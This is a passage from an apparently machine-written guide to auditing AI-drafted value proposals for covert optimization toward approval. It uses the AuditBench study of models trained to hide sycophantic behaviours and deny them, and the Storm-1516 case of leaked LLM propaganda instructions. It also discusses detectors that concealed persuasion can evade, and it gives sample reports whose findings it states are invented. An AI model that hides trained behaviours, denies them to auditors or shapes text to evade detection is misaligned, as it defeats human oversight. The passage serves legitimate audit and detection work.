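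Approval can also drop because readers find the neutral version dull or fail to picture the harm that the original described. Asking them what the proposal would require in one or two cases helps to separate those who changed their minds from those who didn't understand. Some drafts will pass despite being vague or one-sided. QUIET, which suggests that AI systems "might balance honesty with kindness", is already neutral, and people may approve of it because they read it in opposite ways. DENSE persuades with one-sided facts, and a faithful restatement would keep them all.

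### Checking claims, omissions and drafting records

The reviewer of a draft like DENSE has to ask which surveys showed that most patients want their full prognosis, whom the surveys covered, and whether anyone asked the patients again after they heard it. With the last question, the reviewer would bring up the patients who regretted asking for their prognosis.

Schnell recommends a similar approach for student essays. A finished text can't supply new evidence, but a teacher can ask the student where a fact came from, ask them to restate the argument in different terms, or add an unexpected assumption, choosing each question based on the last answer. The people responsible for a value proposal can answer such questions too. If nobody can explain why the proposal ranks candour above gentleness, that ranking lacks a defensible reason, whether or not anyone optimized the proposal to persuade.

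Asking the drafting model whether its developers trained it to win approval is much less useful. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models built with hidden behaviours, including sycophantic deference, and trained not to admit to them when asked directly. A denial from such a model is no evidence that the behaviour is absent, and an ordinary model may have no information about its own training.

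Drafting records are the direct evidence. For a system that resembles the Habermas Machine, a reviewer would ask for:

- the model version and the full instructions
- the data used to train the generative model and the reward model
- every candidate statement, including the rejected ones
- the predicted ranking of the candidates for each participant
- the rule that picked the winner

The rejected candidates are nearly ideal control drafts because the same model wrote them at the same time from the same opinions. The reviewer can check whether candidates with more praise or vaguer wording received higher predicted rankings. If they did, the selection favoured that marker, even if the winner does not contain it.

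Schnell points out that a valid digital signature on a record doesn't prove that the record is true or complete. Someone could run the system ten times and submit only the records of the most popular result. If an independent party kept the records from the start, they would be harder to alter or leave out afterwards.

### A case in which the instructions leaked

Investigators can rarely compare a text's style with the instructions behind it. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) could do so for Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence campaign. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets, and compared them with 2,385 articles that journalists had written over the same year, mostly on similar subjects.

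They first measured style and found that the campaign's articles were vaguer, more subjective and more negative, with fewer quotations. The team then had a language model search for traces of the drafting process, and it found some on 50 of the 84 websites. In 81 articles the drafting model had adopted a persona, often an expert with decades of experience. Another 115 contained the drafting model's comments on its task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron, and 42 had stray passages of English.

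One article included a complete ten-point checklist on which the model had reported how it followed each instruction. Icard and colleagues matched the instructions with their measurements:

| Instruction | Measurement | Journalists' articles | Campaign articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the source article | Share of articles with over half their sentences in common with another | 2.5% | 10% |
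| Don't mention other media | Average share of sentences with a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Condemn French and Ukrainian leaders | Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Focus on France's economic problems | Negative tone | Lower and steady | Higher and rising |
| Write positively about Putin | Not measured | – | – |

The match on quotations is the most convincing, because a model that removes every mention of other media will quote less. The first row fits loosely, since the checklist also included an instruction to make the article different from its source. None of the ten points was an instruction to be vague, so they don't directly explain the difference in vagueness. A marker can apparently be common in a campaign's texts even if nobody asked for it.

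The comparison has other weaknesses. The checklist comes from a single article, although the comments elsewhere suggest that similar instructions were widely used. The two collections differ in several ways, since people wrote one for a mainstream press group and machines wrote the other for a propaganda campaign. Control drafts from the same model would have separated the effect of the instructions from that of machine writing. The researchers also didn't check the leak detector against human labels, so the counts are approximate.

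To find out which model the campaign had used, the team had seven models rewrite the campaign's articles and the journalists', expecting a model to change AI-written text less than human text. The three suspected Llama models did change the campaign's articles less, but so did Mistral and a model based on it, which nobody had suspected. A reviewer who needs control drafts but doesn't know which model drafted the proposal could use this method to narrow the choice, but not to identify the model.

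The case is a reason to inspect any available records when evaluating value proposals. The style measurements alone could show only that the articles were unusual, and it was the leaked instructions that showed their purpose. Finding no instructions would have proved little, because a more careful operator would have deleted them.

### Wording the report

Two forensic bodies disagree about how to describe weak evidence. On the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, a likelihood ratio between 1 and 3 doesn't help to decide between two explanations, and one between 3 and 10 makes the findings "slightly more probable" under the first. SWGDAM's *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios* (2025), written by a North American working group on DNA analysis, describe anything from 2 to 100 as "limited support" and reject an inconclusive zone around 1. SWGDAM's approach is better for value proposals,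 because several small ratios can combine into a large one. A single flag with a ratio of 2.1 wouldn't help to decide on the Regulator's scale, but fifteen such flags among fifty drafts produced a combined ratio of 53.

Both bodies warn about misreadings. The Regulator discourages the phrase "consistent with" because findings may be just as consistent with the alternative. It also wants experts to explain that a ratio isn't the probability that an explanation is true. SWGDAM cites research in which people took weak evidence for one side as strong evidence for the other, so a report should state plainly which side the evidence supports.

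The three sample reports below follow this advice. Their findings are invented, and the ratios in the negative report use the borrowed news rates. A real report would need rates from value proposals.

A positive report:

Reviewers compared the proposal with 99 control drafts from the same model, using a combined score they had fixed beforehand, and the proposal ranked first. In trials on drafts of known history, 48 of 400 optimized drafts and 4 of 400 control drafts scored this high. A score this high is therefore about 12 times as likely if someone optimized the proposal for approval as if no one did. Because the counts are small, the true ratio could be from about 4 to 33. This ratio alone doesn't give the probability that someone optimized the proposal, which also depends on other evidence about its origin. It doesn't show that the proposal is wrong or that anyone meant to deceive.

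A negative report:

> The detector did not flag the proposal. A proposal written without pressure to win approval is about 3.7 times as likely to go unflagged as one openly optimized for approval, but only about 1.2 times as likely as one optimized while avoiding these markers. The result is therefore evidence against open persuasion, but almost no evidence against concealed persuasion. Reviewers traced all six factual claims to their sources and found one relevant study that the proposal omits. They did not have access to the drafting records.

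An inconclusive report:

> The proposal ranked third among 20 drafts. An ordinary draft would rank third or higher 15% of the time. The result is 0.8 to 3 times as likely if someone optimized the proposal as if nobody did, depending on how an optimizer would work. It barely changes the probability that someone optimized the proposal, and it does not clear the proposal. Fifty more proposals from the same system, each with its own control drafts, or a record of the candidates the system rejected, could settle the question.
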